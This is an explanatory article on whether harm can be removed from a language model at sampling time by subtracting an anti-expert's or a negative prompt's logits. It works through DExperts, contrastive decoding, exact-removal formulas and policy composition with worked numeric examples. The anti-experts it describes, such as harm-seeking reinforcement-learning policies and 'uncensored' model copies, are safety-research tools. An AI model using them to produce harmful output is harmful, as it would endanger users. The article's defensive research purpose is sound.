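# Can harm be subtracted from a language model at sampling time?

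## What it means to subtract harm while a model is writing

A large language model is a computer program that writes by estimating what is likely to come next in a text, adding one small piece, and repeating the process. Developers who dislike what a model writes usually train it further. Some researchers have tried the less expensive method of leaving the model unchanged and adjusting its predictions before each piece is chosen. They run a second model beside the first, or the same model under a different instruction, and combine the two sets of predictions at every step. When the second set predicts toxic or dangerous text, they subtract it from the first. They hope to remove the harm without changing anything else.

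The formula for the subtraction fits on one line. Whether it reliably suppresses harm is harder to determine and depends on what researchers subtract, how strongly they subtract it, and how they measure the result.

### How a model picks the next word

The small pieces are called tokens, and they can be short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.7) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling.

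Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by e.

Programs rarely sample from the whole vocabulary, because the thousands of very unlikely tokens together have a real chance of being picked and derailing the text. A common method, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, often 90 percent. Researchers call a language model a "policy" when they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to tokens or whole answers. A composed policy combines several models or prompts at sampling time.

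### The composition rule

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, gave the rule its usual form. It involves a base model, which is the one to steer, an expert that models wanted text, and an anti-expert that models unwanted text. For every token:

composed logit = base + α × (expert − anti-expert)

The number α is the guidance strength, and when it is zero the base model writes as usual. In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

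Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The word "his" probably leads somewhere innocent (his coat, say), and "her" may lead to violence. A model of toxic text puts more weight on "her". With invented logits for these two words alone, and α at 1, the sums come out like this:

| Next word | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Composed | Composed without an expert |
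|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| her | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The base model gives "his" and "her" equal probability. Composition raises the probability of "his" to about 95 percent, and α = 2 would raise it above 99 percent. "Her" is not a toxic word. The method responds to where a sentence may be heading, which a list of banned words cannot do, but it also lowers the probability of every harmless sentence that would have continued with "her".

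The last column shows anti-only subtraction, for cases where there is no separate expert. Putting the base model in the expert's place gives:

composed logit = (1 + α) × base − α × anti-expert

If the anti-expert and the base model agree on every logit, subtraction leaves the base model unchanged, so all the steering comes from their differences. But an anti-expert trained on toxic online comments differs from the base model both in being toxic and in sounding like an online comment, and anti-only subtraction penalises both. Liu and colleagues trained their expert on non-toxic comments from the same collection so that the shared comment style would cancel. Their anti-only variant, which lacks this expert, lost fluency.

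Plain subtraction can also favor nonsense, so researchers add a plausibility cutoff. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) found this problem in *Contrastive Decoding* when they subtracted a small model's predictions from a large one's. In one example, the large model gave the string "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model gave it a probability tens of thousands of times lower, so subtraction scored it above every sensible word. Their cutoff discards every token with less than a tenth of the probability of the large model's top choice. Liu and colleagues similarly restrict the choice to the base model's nucleus before they add or subtract anything. When the base model is nearly certain, a cutoff may leave only one candidate, and then subtraction has no effect. This protects easy, correct words, but it would also protect a harmful word that the model was nearly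 certain of.

### Where the negative component comes from

The oldest way to get something to subtract is to train a model on bad text. Liu and colleagues took GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained copies of it further on public comments that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. They trained one copy, the anti-expert, on the roughly 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and another, the expert, on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. So harm here means whatever those annotators objected to in those comments.

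A negative prompt needs no training. The same model runs twice at each step, once with the ordinary instruction and once with an instruction that draws out the unwanted behaviour, and the program subtracts the second set of predictions. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, wrote the rule as negative + γ × (wanted − negative). This is the same as anti-only subtraction with γ equal to 1 + α, so γ = 1 means no subtraction. Their negative prompt was a chatbot's harmless default instruction, which they subtracted to make the bot follow an edited version more closely, for instance one asking for a sad response. Subtracting a harmful persona is a small step from there, but the claim that it works needs separate evidence.

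An anti-expert can combine an altered model with an unsafe prompt. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unsafe instruction to an "uncensored" copy of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and subtracts the copy's output from the ordinary model's. The formula is base − α × anti-expert, with no factor of 1 + α on the base, so at α = 1 everything the two models have in common cancels, including grammar. A strength of 1 can be a different intervention in another paper, so readers should check the formulas before comparing results.

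A newer way to produce a model for subtraction is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring function (the reward) grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rewarding failure therefore produces a model, or policy, that tends to give bad answers. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained one positive policy for each goal and a single negative policy whose reward is high whenever an answer fails on any of the goals. The policies share one underlying model and differ only in a short learned prefix. The program adds the positive policies' logits with adjustable weights and subtracts the negative policy's logits.

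On three datasets that test helpfulness and safety together, this system scored slightly higher for harmlessness than the other reinforcement-learning methods the team tried (3.65 against 3.49 on the first dataset and 6.36 against 6.34 on the last). It is unclear how much the subtraction contributed, because Liang and colleagues removed the negative policy only in a test of tool use. Removing it there lowered one accuracy measure from 36.2 to 34.8 percent and barely changed correct formatting. When they varied the other weights, they kept the negative policy's weight very small, at 0.05.

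Some theory supports combining trained policies in this way. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) works with the log-ratio, which is the log of a trained policy's probability for a text minus the log of its starting model's probability. If training rewards a model and penalises it for drifting from its starting point, the ideal trained policy's log-ratio equals the reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. Adding log-ratios therefore adds rewards. By the same algebra, subtracting the log-ratio of a policy trained on a harmful reward penalises that reward. Hamidieh and colleagues used the sums to predict what training on a new reward would produce, and did not test the suppression of harm. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a related split to models that choose actions. It trains one policy to maximise a reward and another to minimise it, then uses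 a weighted combination of the two to choose actions.

All three kinds of component act on the model's predictions, whereas other methods change its weights (the numbers it learns in training) or its activations (the numbers it computes internally while running).

### Where the idea came from, and why people like it

The mathematics comes from Geoffrey Hinton's 2002 work on products of experts, which multiplies the probabilities from several models and rescales them, so that an outcome is likely only if no model gives it a probability near zero. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logs, which is why adding logits works. Liu and colleagues applied this to whole language models in 2021, dividing by the anti-expert's probabilities. In 2022, Li and colleagues' contrastive decoding used subtraction to reduce repetition and drift rather than toxicity. It subtracted an "amateur",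 a much smaller model from the same family, because small models are prone to these problems.

Meanwhile, people who make pictures with AI had arrived at nearly the same formula. Classifier-free guidance pushes an image model's prediction towards a text description and away from its prediction without one. Users soon learned to replace the missing description with a list of things they did not want, such as "bad hands". Sanchez and colleagues applied this to text in 2023. Subtraction now belongs to a larger family of methods. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes others that steer the next-token probabilities with classifiers, or with reward models that score a partly written text.

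The appeal is mostly practical. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) points out that training a new policy for every balance between, say, helpfulness and safety is expensive. Composition lets a user change the balance by changing a number. (The same paper warns that combining predictions token by token generally gives a different result from combining whole answers.) Components are also easy to swap. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 with their GPT-2 experts, even though OpenAI's interface gave them only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Someone with a different idea of harm could in principle train a small anti-expert on it and use that instead, if the models share a vocabulary.

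It isn't free. Each component has to make its own prediction for every token, so a negative prompt roughly doubles the computation.

### How researchers measure success

Most of the early evidence rests on Perspective API, an online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the standard test around this score in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*. They collected 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web and had models continue them, typically 25 times each. They reported the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

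The toxicity scores have known biases. Gehman and colleagues cite findings that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. A method that made a model stop mentioning gay people would therefore improve its toxicity score, even though a careful test should catch such over-suppression. The scores also depend heavily on swearwords. They are less reliable on machine-written text, which is what they are used to rate here. When three of the researchers rated samples of 100 texts themselves, their ratings correlated with Perspective's at 0.83 for human writing and 0.65 for GPT-2's.

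Hartmann and nine co-authors (2026) add that Perspective's model sometimes changed without version numbers or notice, and that its labels reflect one company's definition of a contested idea. Scores from different years may therefore not be comparable. The old tests also can't be rerun after December 31, 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

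Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency. A reference model computes how probable each token in the finished text was, given the ones before it, and perplexity is e raised to the average of the negative logs of those probabilities. A value of 25 means that the reference model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had 25 equally likely tokens to choose from. Lower values count as more fluent, but dull, repetitive text and stock apologies also score well because they are easy to predict. A few very bad outputs can also raise the average sharply. Liu and colleagues traced one rival method's very high perplexity to occasional outputs that had degenerated completely.

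Chat models need a different measure because they typically avoid harm by refusing. The natural measure is a pair of refusal rates, one on harmful requests, where a refusal is welcome, and one on harmless requests, where it is over-refusal. Even both rates together are not enough, because a broken model can look safe and willing by producing gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem. As they raised α from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.3 to 6.6 percent, but the quality score of answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to nearly zero. They used one model to judge harmfulness and another to judge quality, and both can make mistakes.

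### What "reliable" has to mean

It is easy to do well on any one of these measures. A model that writes nothing at all is never toxic. A claim that subtraction suppresses harm *reliably* should therefore pass four tests together:

1. Harm falls, by a measure that does more than count rude words.
2. Harmless content survives, including harmless content that looks like the harmful kind: a question about how a poison works, or a sentence about a gay man.
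3. The text stays fluent, and still answers the question.
4. The effect holds for harms that the negative component was not built from, at the same α. Sanchez and colleagues caution that a strength which works in one context may suit another badly, and someone who has to retune α for each new harm must already know what the harm is.

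## Theory: how subtracting a harmful distribution differs from ruling harm out

Probability theory gives an exact formula for removing one kind of text from a model's output, including how much to subtract at each step. The amount depends on the harm prior, h, which is the probability that the continuation will be harmful given the text so far. The usual composition rule omits h, which is one reason a subtraction strength that suits one context can be badly wrong in another. The rule also subtracts log probabilities, whereas the exact formula subtracts the probabilities themselves, and this causes different problems.

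### Removing harm exactly

Imagine collecting everything the base model might write after a given beginning and sorting it into a harmful pile and a harmless one. The harmful pile holds a share h of the total. Let q be the probability of some next token in the harmful pile and s its probability in the harmless pile. The base model's own probability for that token, p, is the average of the two, weighted by the size of the piles:

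p = h × q + (1 − h) × s

The goal is to sample from s. Someone who knows p, q and h can solve for it:

s = (p − h × q) / (1 − h)

Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, derive this for models that generate a whole sequence of tokens by gradual refinement, but the algebra is the same for a model that writes left to right. They also rewrite it in a form that is easier to compare with the decoding rules:

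s = p − (h / (1 − h)) × (q − p)

The strength of the subtraction is therefore h / (1 − h), the odds of harm. It is about 0.43 when three in ten continuations are harmful and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is.

Suppose the sentence from Liu and colleagues that breaks off at "he grabbed" can continue with only four tokens: "hand", "her", "keys" and a junk token that makes no sense there. The base model and anti-expert probabilities below are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

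| Next token | Base (p) | Anti-expert (q) | Exact removal, h = 0.3 | Anti-only, α = 1 | Anti-only, α = 2 | Anti-only, α = 1, junk cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.586 | 0.355 | 0.014 | 0.620 |
| her | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.171 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.112 |
| keys | 0.19 | 0.0999 | 0.229 | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.269 |
| junk | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.426 | 0.979 | 0 |

Exact removal correctly leaves "her" with a probability of 0.171. Harmful text accounts for 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 of the 0.30 probability that the base model gives "her". The other 0.12 comes from harmless sentences in which he grabs her coat or her suitcase, and dividing it by 0.7 gives 0.171. If the model samples "her", the danger is greater at the next token, so the recipe subtracts more there.

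### Why subtracting logs promotes junk

Anti-only subtraction starts from the same p and q. Written in probabilities, it gives each token a weight of

p^(1+α) / q^α

and then rescales the weights to add up to one. At α = 1 the junk token rises from 1 percent to about 43 percent. At α = 2 it takes 98 percent, and the model writes almost nothing else.

Bayes' rule shows why. If a token is chosen, the new probability of harm is h × q / p. With h at 0.3, that comes to 0.60 after "her", 0.18 after "hand", 0.16 after "keys" and 0.003 after the junk token. Exact removal multiplies each base probability by the chance that the text stays harmless, which is 0.40 for "her", 0.82 for "hand", 0.84 for "keys" and 0.997 for the junk. Anti-only subtraction instead *divides* each base probability by the chance of harm, raised to the power α. (The h inside that chance is the same for every token, so it drops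 out in the rescaling.)

Both operations lower the probability of "her", but they treat tokens that are already fairly safe differently. Multiplying the junk token by 0.997 and "hand" by 0.82 gives the junk token a small advantage. Dividing them by 0.003 and 0.18 instead gives it an advantage of 60 to 1, or 3,600 to 1 at α = 2. Division keeps boosting a token for being safer long after it is safe enough. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu et al., 2024) describes the same mismatch in negative prompts for image models, where the standard method also divides by the probability of the unwanted content when it should multiply by the probability that the content is absent.

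Rare tokens benefit most because a ratio of two probabilities is largest when the denominator is close to zero, and models don't estimate such small probabilities very reliably. If the anti-expert gave the junk token a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, nobody reading its output would notice. But under the anti-only rule at α = 1, the junk token's share would rise from 43 to 88 percent, while under exact removal it would stay at 1.4 percent. The anti-only rule has no limit on how much it can multiply a token's probability, while exact removal can multiply it by at most 1 / (1 − h), which is 1.43 here.

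Negative prompts have this problem too. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts a model's predictions under a good and a bad prompt, warns that a token can score too high just because it is extremely unlikely under the bad prompt.

### What a plausibility cutoff repairs

A plausibility cutoff removes such tokens before the subtraction. Li and colleagues set the cutoff at a tenth of the top token's probability, which is 0.05 in the example, so it removes the junk token and keeps the other three. The 90 percent nucleus that Liu and colleagues use would keep the same three. The last column of the table shows the resulting probabilities of 0.62, 0.11 and 0.27, which are reasonably close to the exact answer for h = 0.3. When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff from contrastive decoding, the perplexity of the text rose from about 18 to about 200,000.

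The cutoff also prevents bad continuations from outscoring easily predicted ones. In Li and colleagues' example, the models write "unicorn" in two pieces. After "unic", both the large and small models give the second piece a probability of about 0.99, so subtracting one model's score from the other's leaves nearly zero, and without the cutoff some bad continuation would score higher.

Subtraction can still rank the surviving tokens wrongly. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls one version of this error "obvious blindness". In its example, a question's clues point to bees. Even a tiny model gives "bees" a high probability, but only the large model also gives "invertebrates" a substantial one. Subtracting the tiny model's logits therefore moves "invertebrates" to the top, a worse answer because many invertebrates can't fly.

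Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives "bees", the better answer, a probability of 0.60 and "invertebrates" 0.20, while the subtracted model gives them 0.60 and 0.05. Both words clear the cutoff. At α = 1 their weights are 0.60 and 0.80, so the worse answer ranks first. If the subtracted model were a model of harm, exact removal would reverse the order only if h, the share of continuations that are harmful, were above 0.73. A safety filter that subtracts log-probabilities can reverse it even when h is lower, because harmful text also contains ordinary correct words. Raising the cutoff until only the top choice remains would prevent this, but the subtraction would then have no effect. Chang and colleagues also note that a severe cutoff makes the output much less varied.

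Readers of the experiments can also mistake a cutoff's effect for that of subtraction, because a cutoff changes the output on its own. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe pictures and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. A popular fix subtracts the model's predictions for a degraded copy of the picture. In one model, plain sampling scored 57.4 on a measure of invented objects (lower is better), and subtraction with a cutoff scored 57.2. The cutoff without subtraction scored 53.4, and taking the most likely token every time scored 50.0. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtracted difference with random noise of a similar size, the score was 51.4, better than with the actual difference.

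Their explanation is that the degraded run still held much of the information about which objects were present, so this information was on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancelled. The result does not carry over directly to harm, which is a different problem from invented objects, but it does mean that a test of subtraction needs a comparison with the cutoff alone. Liu and colleagues' comparison is sound in this respect because they used a 90 percent nucleus for the rival methods too.

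### Why the right strength depends on h

The last column of the table looks good partly because h is 0.3. Suppose instead that only one continuation in a hundred is harmful (h = 0.01), and keep p and q the same. Exact removal now gives "hand" a probability of 0.502, "her" 0.297, "keys" 0.191 and the junk token 0.010, almost the same as in the base model. Anti-only subtraction at α = 1, with the cutoff, still lowers "her" to 0.11. This removes nearly two-thirds of the sentences that would have continued with "her", 98 percent of which were harmless. The formula causes this over-suppression even when both models are perfect.

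For tokens on which the base model and the anti-expert nearly agree, subtracting logs with α set to h / (1 − h) closely approximates exact removal. We can therefore roughly convert a guidance strength into an assumption about what share of continuations are harmful. An α of 1 corresponds to half, and the α of 2 that Liu and colleagues chose for their main toxicity tests corresponds to two-thirds. In a recipe for lemon cake, almost no continuations are harmful, so α should be practically zero.

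A fixed α does no damage in the cake recipe as long as the anti-expert also predicts a cake recipe there, because two equal predictions cancel. But an anti-expert trained on toxic comments is unlikely to predict a good recipe, and may well predict an angry comment about cake. The difference between the models then has little to do with any danger in the recipe, but the rule still applies it at full strength.

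The right strength also changes within a sentence. After "he grabbed", it is 0.43. If the next token is "her", the probability of harm, h, rises to 0.60 and the right strength rises to 1.5. If the next token is "keys", the right strength falls to 0.19. In principle, a program could track these changes by multiplying h by q / p each time it adds a token, and Koulischer and colleagues' 2026 method does essentially this. Some image generators estimate h in a related way as the picture forms. More crudely, some chat systems use subtraction only when a request looks dangerous.

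Someone still has to supply the starting value, because p and q do not determine it. The four pairs of probabilities in the table are consistent with any h from 0 up to 0.5, above which the formula gives "her" a negative probability. The method in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Takagi and Sugiyama, 2026) has the same limitation. It trains a classifier to recognise unwanted output, using examples of it and unlabelled output, and the training works only if somebody knows or can estimate the overall share of unwanted output.

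Koulischer and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens without that number. They trained a model to write antibody sequences, which are strings of amino acids, and tried to remove one genetic family at a time. Without guidance, a common family made up 27.8 percent of the output and a rare one 3.2 percent. A fixed strength tuned on the common family cut it to 1.3 percent. The same strength was far too much for the rare family, where it raised the distance between the model's output and the population it should have produced from 0.007 to 0.326. A fixed strength tuned on the rare family was too weak for the common one and left it at 18.6 percent. Their own method, which starts from the family's actual share and adjusts as it goes, cut the common family to 1.0 percent and the rare one to 1.6 percent with one group of settings, with distances of 0.074 and 0.010.

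This is good evidence that strength should follow h, although the team tuned its own method to do well on both families. Families of antibodies are also much easier to define than harm. In ordinary text the advantage seems to shrink. When Koulischer and colleagues used the method to keep a language model off a topic, it worked only as well as telling the model in the prompt to avoid it.

Users who want to be stricter than exact removal, for instance because they don't trust their estimate of h, can do so without promoting junk. Takagi and Sugiyama multiply the base probability by the chance of harmlessness raised to a power λ, so that λ = 0 changes nothing, λ = 1 is exact removal, and higher values are stricter. Applied to the four tokens at h = 0.3, λ = 2 lowers "her" from 0.17 to 0.09 and leaves the junk token below 0.02. Takagi and Sugiyama object that the strength setting in earlier image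 methods "carries no density-level meaning", meaning that turning it up does not aim at any stated distribution. For a single token of text, one can write the distribution down, but the user still can't tell from α how much harm will be left.

Exact removal also has a weakness. It assumes that q is the harmful part of what this particular base model would write, which a separately trained anti-expert is not. If h is 0.3 and the anti-expert gives some piece of forum slang four times the base model's probability, the formula produces a negative number. Subtracting logits avoids this because softmax always turns the result into a valid set of probabilities, as Koulischer and colleagues noted in 2026. This is convenient for engineers, who also don't need h, but it means they get no warning when the anti-expert is badly matched.

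### How far subtraction can overshoot

Anti-only subtraction can also be written as base + α × (base − anti-expert). It follows the line from the anti-expert's logits to the base model's and continues past them. Chang and colleagues proved that contrastive decoding extrapolates in the same way. If logits change linearly with the logarithm of model size, subtracting a small model's logits from a large one's gives the logits of a still larger model, up to a scale factor. This helps as long as the trend continues. For harm, the hope is that moving further from the anti-expert keeps making the text safer while leaving it sensible, but the formula doesn't determine how far to go.

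Bell curves make the overshoot easy to calculate. Put text on a single scale, and let the base model's output follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², where the variance measures the spread. Let the anti-expert's output follow another with mean m and the same variance. Multiplying out p^(1+α) / q^α gives a third normal distribution with that same variance and a mean of

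μ + α × (μ − m)

If the base model's mean is 0, the anti-expert's is 1 and both variances are 1, then α = 1 moves the mean to −1, α = 2 to −2 and α = 10 to −10. At α = 2, half of the output falls below −2, compared with only 2.3 percent of the base model's output. With h at 0.3, exact removal could raise that share to 3.3 percent at most. Subtraction also pushes equally hard everywhere on the scale, including places far from anything the anti-expert would write.

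Things get worse when the anti-expert is narrower than the base model, which is the natural case, since harmful text is only a part of what a general model can produce. Write τ² for the anti-expert's variance. A narrow bell curve falls towards zero faster than a wide one, so dividing by it makes the far ends of the result larger. Once α reaches

τ² / (σ² − τ²)

the ends no longer shrink at all, the total is infinite, and no valid distribution exists. With an anti-expert that has half the base model's variance, this happens at α = 1, and with two-thirds of the variance it happens at α = 2. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the general condition for dividing one normal distribution by a power of another, and the limit here follows from it. They say that the distribution being divided out must be broad relative to the other one. An anti-expert for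 a specific harm is usually the opposite.

In 2024, Koulischer and colleagues tested a version of this by trying to remove one bell curve from a mixture of several. The exact method reproduced the remaining curves, but the standard negative prompt failed completely at the same nominal strength. They caution that such a stark failure in one dimension may not carry over to spaces with many dimensions, such as images.

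A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its weights always have a finite total and can be normalized. But the method still pulls probability towards unlikely tokens. As α grows, all the probability moves to the token with the highest ratio of p to q, whether or not it makes sense. In the four-token example that is the junk token, which already has 98 percent of the probability at α = 2. With a cutoff, the probability moves instead to the surviving token with the highest ratio. Here that is "keys", which overtakes "hand" at an α of about 7.3, even though the base model gives "hand" more than twice the probability and neither word is harmful.

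### The defence: a matched expert

Most of the problems so far come from using the base model as its own expert. If the expert is instead Liu and colleagues' separate model of non-toxic comments, the rule multiplies each base probability by (expert / anti-expert)^α, and whatever the two comment models share cancels in the ratio.

The junk token shows how much this helps. It is rare in toxic comments because it is rare in all comments, so a matched expert should also give it about 0.0001. Suppose the expert gives "hand" 0.55, "her" 0.25 and "keys" 0.1999. With no cutoff at all, α = 2 then produces these probabilities:

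| Next token | Anti-only, α = 2 | With a matched expert, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| hand | 0.014 | 0.671 |
| her | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| keys | 0.007 | 0.304 |
| junk | 0.979 | 0.004 |

Likewise, if the expert and anti-expert bell curves have equal variances, their effects on the spread cancel, and a valid distribution exists at every α.

Chang and colleagues point out that if the subtracted model was trained on different text from the main model, subtraction reverses its tendencies, whatever they are. In their example, the subtracted model favours "Biden" over "Trump" more than the main model does, so subtracting it pushes the output towards "Trump", even in a sentence about who was president after 2020.

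So the defence is strong on the *direction* of the push, but it requires whoever builds the system to have harmless text that resembles the harmful text in everything except the harm. Non-toxic comments are plentiful, but it is less obvious what the harmless counterpart of a bomb-making guide would be.

But a matched expert does not supply h. The mean of the bell curve still moves in proportion to α without limit, and "her" in the table still falls from 0.30 to 0.02, whether three in ten continuations are harmful or three in a thousand.

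## Theory: composing whole answers and composing one token at a time

As the four-token example showed, subtracting log-probabilities is a poor way to remove harm completely. It suits the milder goal of making an answer less likely the more harmful it is. The composition rule can achieve this exactly if it applies to whole answers, but real systems apply it one token at a time, and the result can be quite different.

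### When subtraction is exact

In reinforcement learning, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is the KL divergence, which is the policy's log-ratio averaged over the answers it writes. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, give a short derivation of the best possible policy. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the average of log(policy / starting model) − reward/β, which training should now make as small as possible. Up to a constant, this is the KL divergence between the policy and

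starting model × exp(reward / β)

rescaled to add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so this distribution is the optimum.

Now let the reward be helpfulness minus λ times harm. The exponential of a difference is a quotient, so the best policy is proportional to

starting model × exp(helpfulness / β) / exp(harm / β)^λ

Suppose someone has already trained one policy on helpfulness alone and another, a harm-seeking policy, on harm alone. Each policy's ratio to the starting model equals the matching exponential, up to a constant for each prompt. The best policy is therefore proportional to

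starting model × (helpful / starting model) / (harm-seeking / starting model)^λ

Hamidieh and colleagues state this identity for any weighted sum of rewards, and here the weight on harm is negative. The weight λ plays the same role as the guidance strength α.

In the invented example below, a request has three possible answers. Before rescaling, the helpfulness reward multiplies the probability of each of the two useful answers by 4, and the harm reward multiplies the harmful answer's probability by 10.

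| Answer | Starting model | Helpful policy | Harm-seeking policy | Composed, λ = 1 | Composed, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refusal | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| useful, harmless | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| useful, harmful | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Subtraction keeps the refusal and the harmless answer in the 1 to 3 ratio they had in the helpful policy, because the harm-seeking policy gives both 0.27 times their original probability. A perfectly trained harm-seeking policy scales the probability of every harmless answer by the same factor, so nonsense doesn't gain the advantage that the junk token had in the four-token example. Anti-only subtraction is also exact with this kind of anti-expert, since it only replaces the helpful policy with the starting model.

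The identity needs three things to hold:

- **A shared starting model.** Both policies must start from the same model, with the same β. (A different β for the harm-seeking policy only changes the exponent, if someone knows it.) Steering GPT-3 with experts built from GPT-2, as Liu and colleagues did, breaks this condition.
- **Full optimisation.** Each policy must reach the optimum for its reward. Hamidieh and colleagues accept that real policies fall short, and treat a policy's log-ratio as the reward it ended up with, whatever its trainers intended. They also note that some common training recipes discard the scale of the reward, and then λ = 1 no longer has a fixed meaning.
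- **Harm as a linear term.** The goal must be a trade-off between helpfulness and harm. With λ = 1 in the example, a harmful answer comes out ahead of a harmless one if helpfulness favours it by more than 10 to 1. A flat prohibition isn't a trade-off, and no finite λ produces one.

### Scores for text the harm-seeking policy avoids

Full optimisation is the weakest of these assumptions. A harm-seeking policy trains on its own answers, which soon become mostly harmful, but the composed policy should write mostly harmless text. Subtraction therefore relies on the harm-seeking policy's probabilities for answers that were rare in its training. The KL penalty doesn't help much, because it is also averaged over the harm-seeking policy's own answers.

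Small errors in those probabilities add up. Suppose the harm-seeking policy has also learned a blunt style, so its log-probability for each token of a polite, harmless answer is 0.05 too low. Over 200 tokens, the error comes to 10. At λ = 1, subtraction then makes the polite answer e^10 (about 22,000) times more likely than it should be.

This is an argument rather than a finding. The nearest evidence, from research on reward models, is mixed. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of scoring an answer. One uses a policy's log-ratio as the score, and the other adds a small scoring layer to the same language model. They trained both on the same pairs of better and worse answers, using six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, and counted how often each ranked new pairs correctly.

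When the researchers paraphrased or translated the test answers, the log-ratios did worse than the scoring layer. Razin and colleagues think this is because the log-ratios depend on particular words. Training that raises the log-ratio of one answer may leave an answer with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. If harm-seeking policies have the same weakness, the subtraction could fail to remove a reworded threat.

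On unfamiliar subjects (mathematics and code), however, the log-ratios did as well as the scoring layer or better. A policy can also give good scores to text it would never write. Razin and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to its start. Its log-ratio picked the correct route in 99.3 percent of test pairs, although the model could not produce a single correct route.

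This is only partly reassuring. The model learned from pairs that always included a wrong route, whereas a harm-seeking policy is trained on few harmless answers once it has stopped writing them. Ranking is also easier than subtraction, which depends on how far apart two scores are as well as on which is higher.

One remedy is to also train the subtracted model on text where subtraction should have no effect. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* to make a model forget particular documents, such as the Harry Potter books. They trained a small assistant model to predict those documents, and to give every token the same probability on text that the main model should keep. Equal probabilities mean equal logits, and subtracting equal logits leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged. In their illustration, the model has to forget Isaac Newton.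 The assistant predicts "physicist" after "Isaac Newton was a famous", so subtraction makes that word less likely. After "Aristotle was a famous", the assistant's predictions are flat, so the main model still gives the right answer.

On TOFU, a benchmark about fictional writers, the model kept all of its general usefulness under this method, while rival methods lost 17 percent on average for comparable forgetting. Ji and colleagues say that training the assistant on paraphrases of the documents as well is essential, which fits Razin and colleagues' result. But a set of documents is clearly defined, and it is much harder to collect examples of everything that a harm filter should leave alone.

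### Why token-by-token composition gives a different answer

Even with perfect policies, nobody can sample from the identity directly, because that requires rescaling over every possible answer, and there are far too many to add up. Programs therefore apply the same formula to each next token and rescale at every step. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that the two procedures generally give different distributions. The distributions match in special cases where the rescaling constants do not depend on what the model has written so far.

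Suppose a model starts half its answers with opening A and half with opening B. Harm follows A in 80 percent of cases and B in 10 percent, so the harm prior at the start is 45 percent. The goal is to multiply the probability of every harmful ending by 0.1. The table gives the resulting share of each kind of text, in rounded percentages.

| Text | Base model | Whole-text rule | Penalty at the last token only | Token-by-token subtraction |
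|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | 40.0 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 5.4 |
| A, harmless | 10.0 | 16.8 | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| B, harmful | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B, harmless | 45.0 | 75.6 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| *All harmful text* | 45.0 | 7.6 | 14.8 | 6.3 |

The whole-text rule multiplies both harmful rows by 0.1 and then rescales all the rows together. This leaves 7.6 percent of the output harmful, and opening A's share falls from half to under a quarter.

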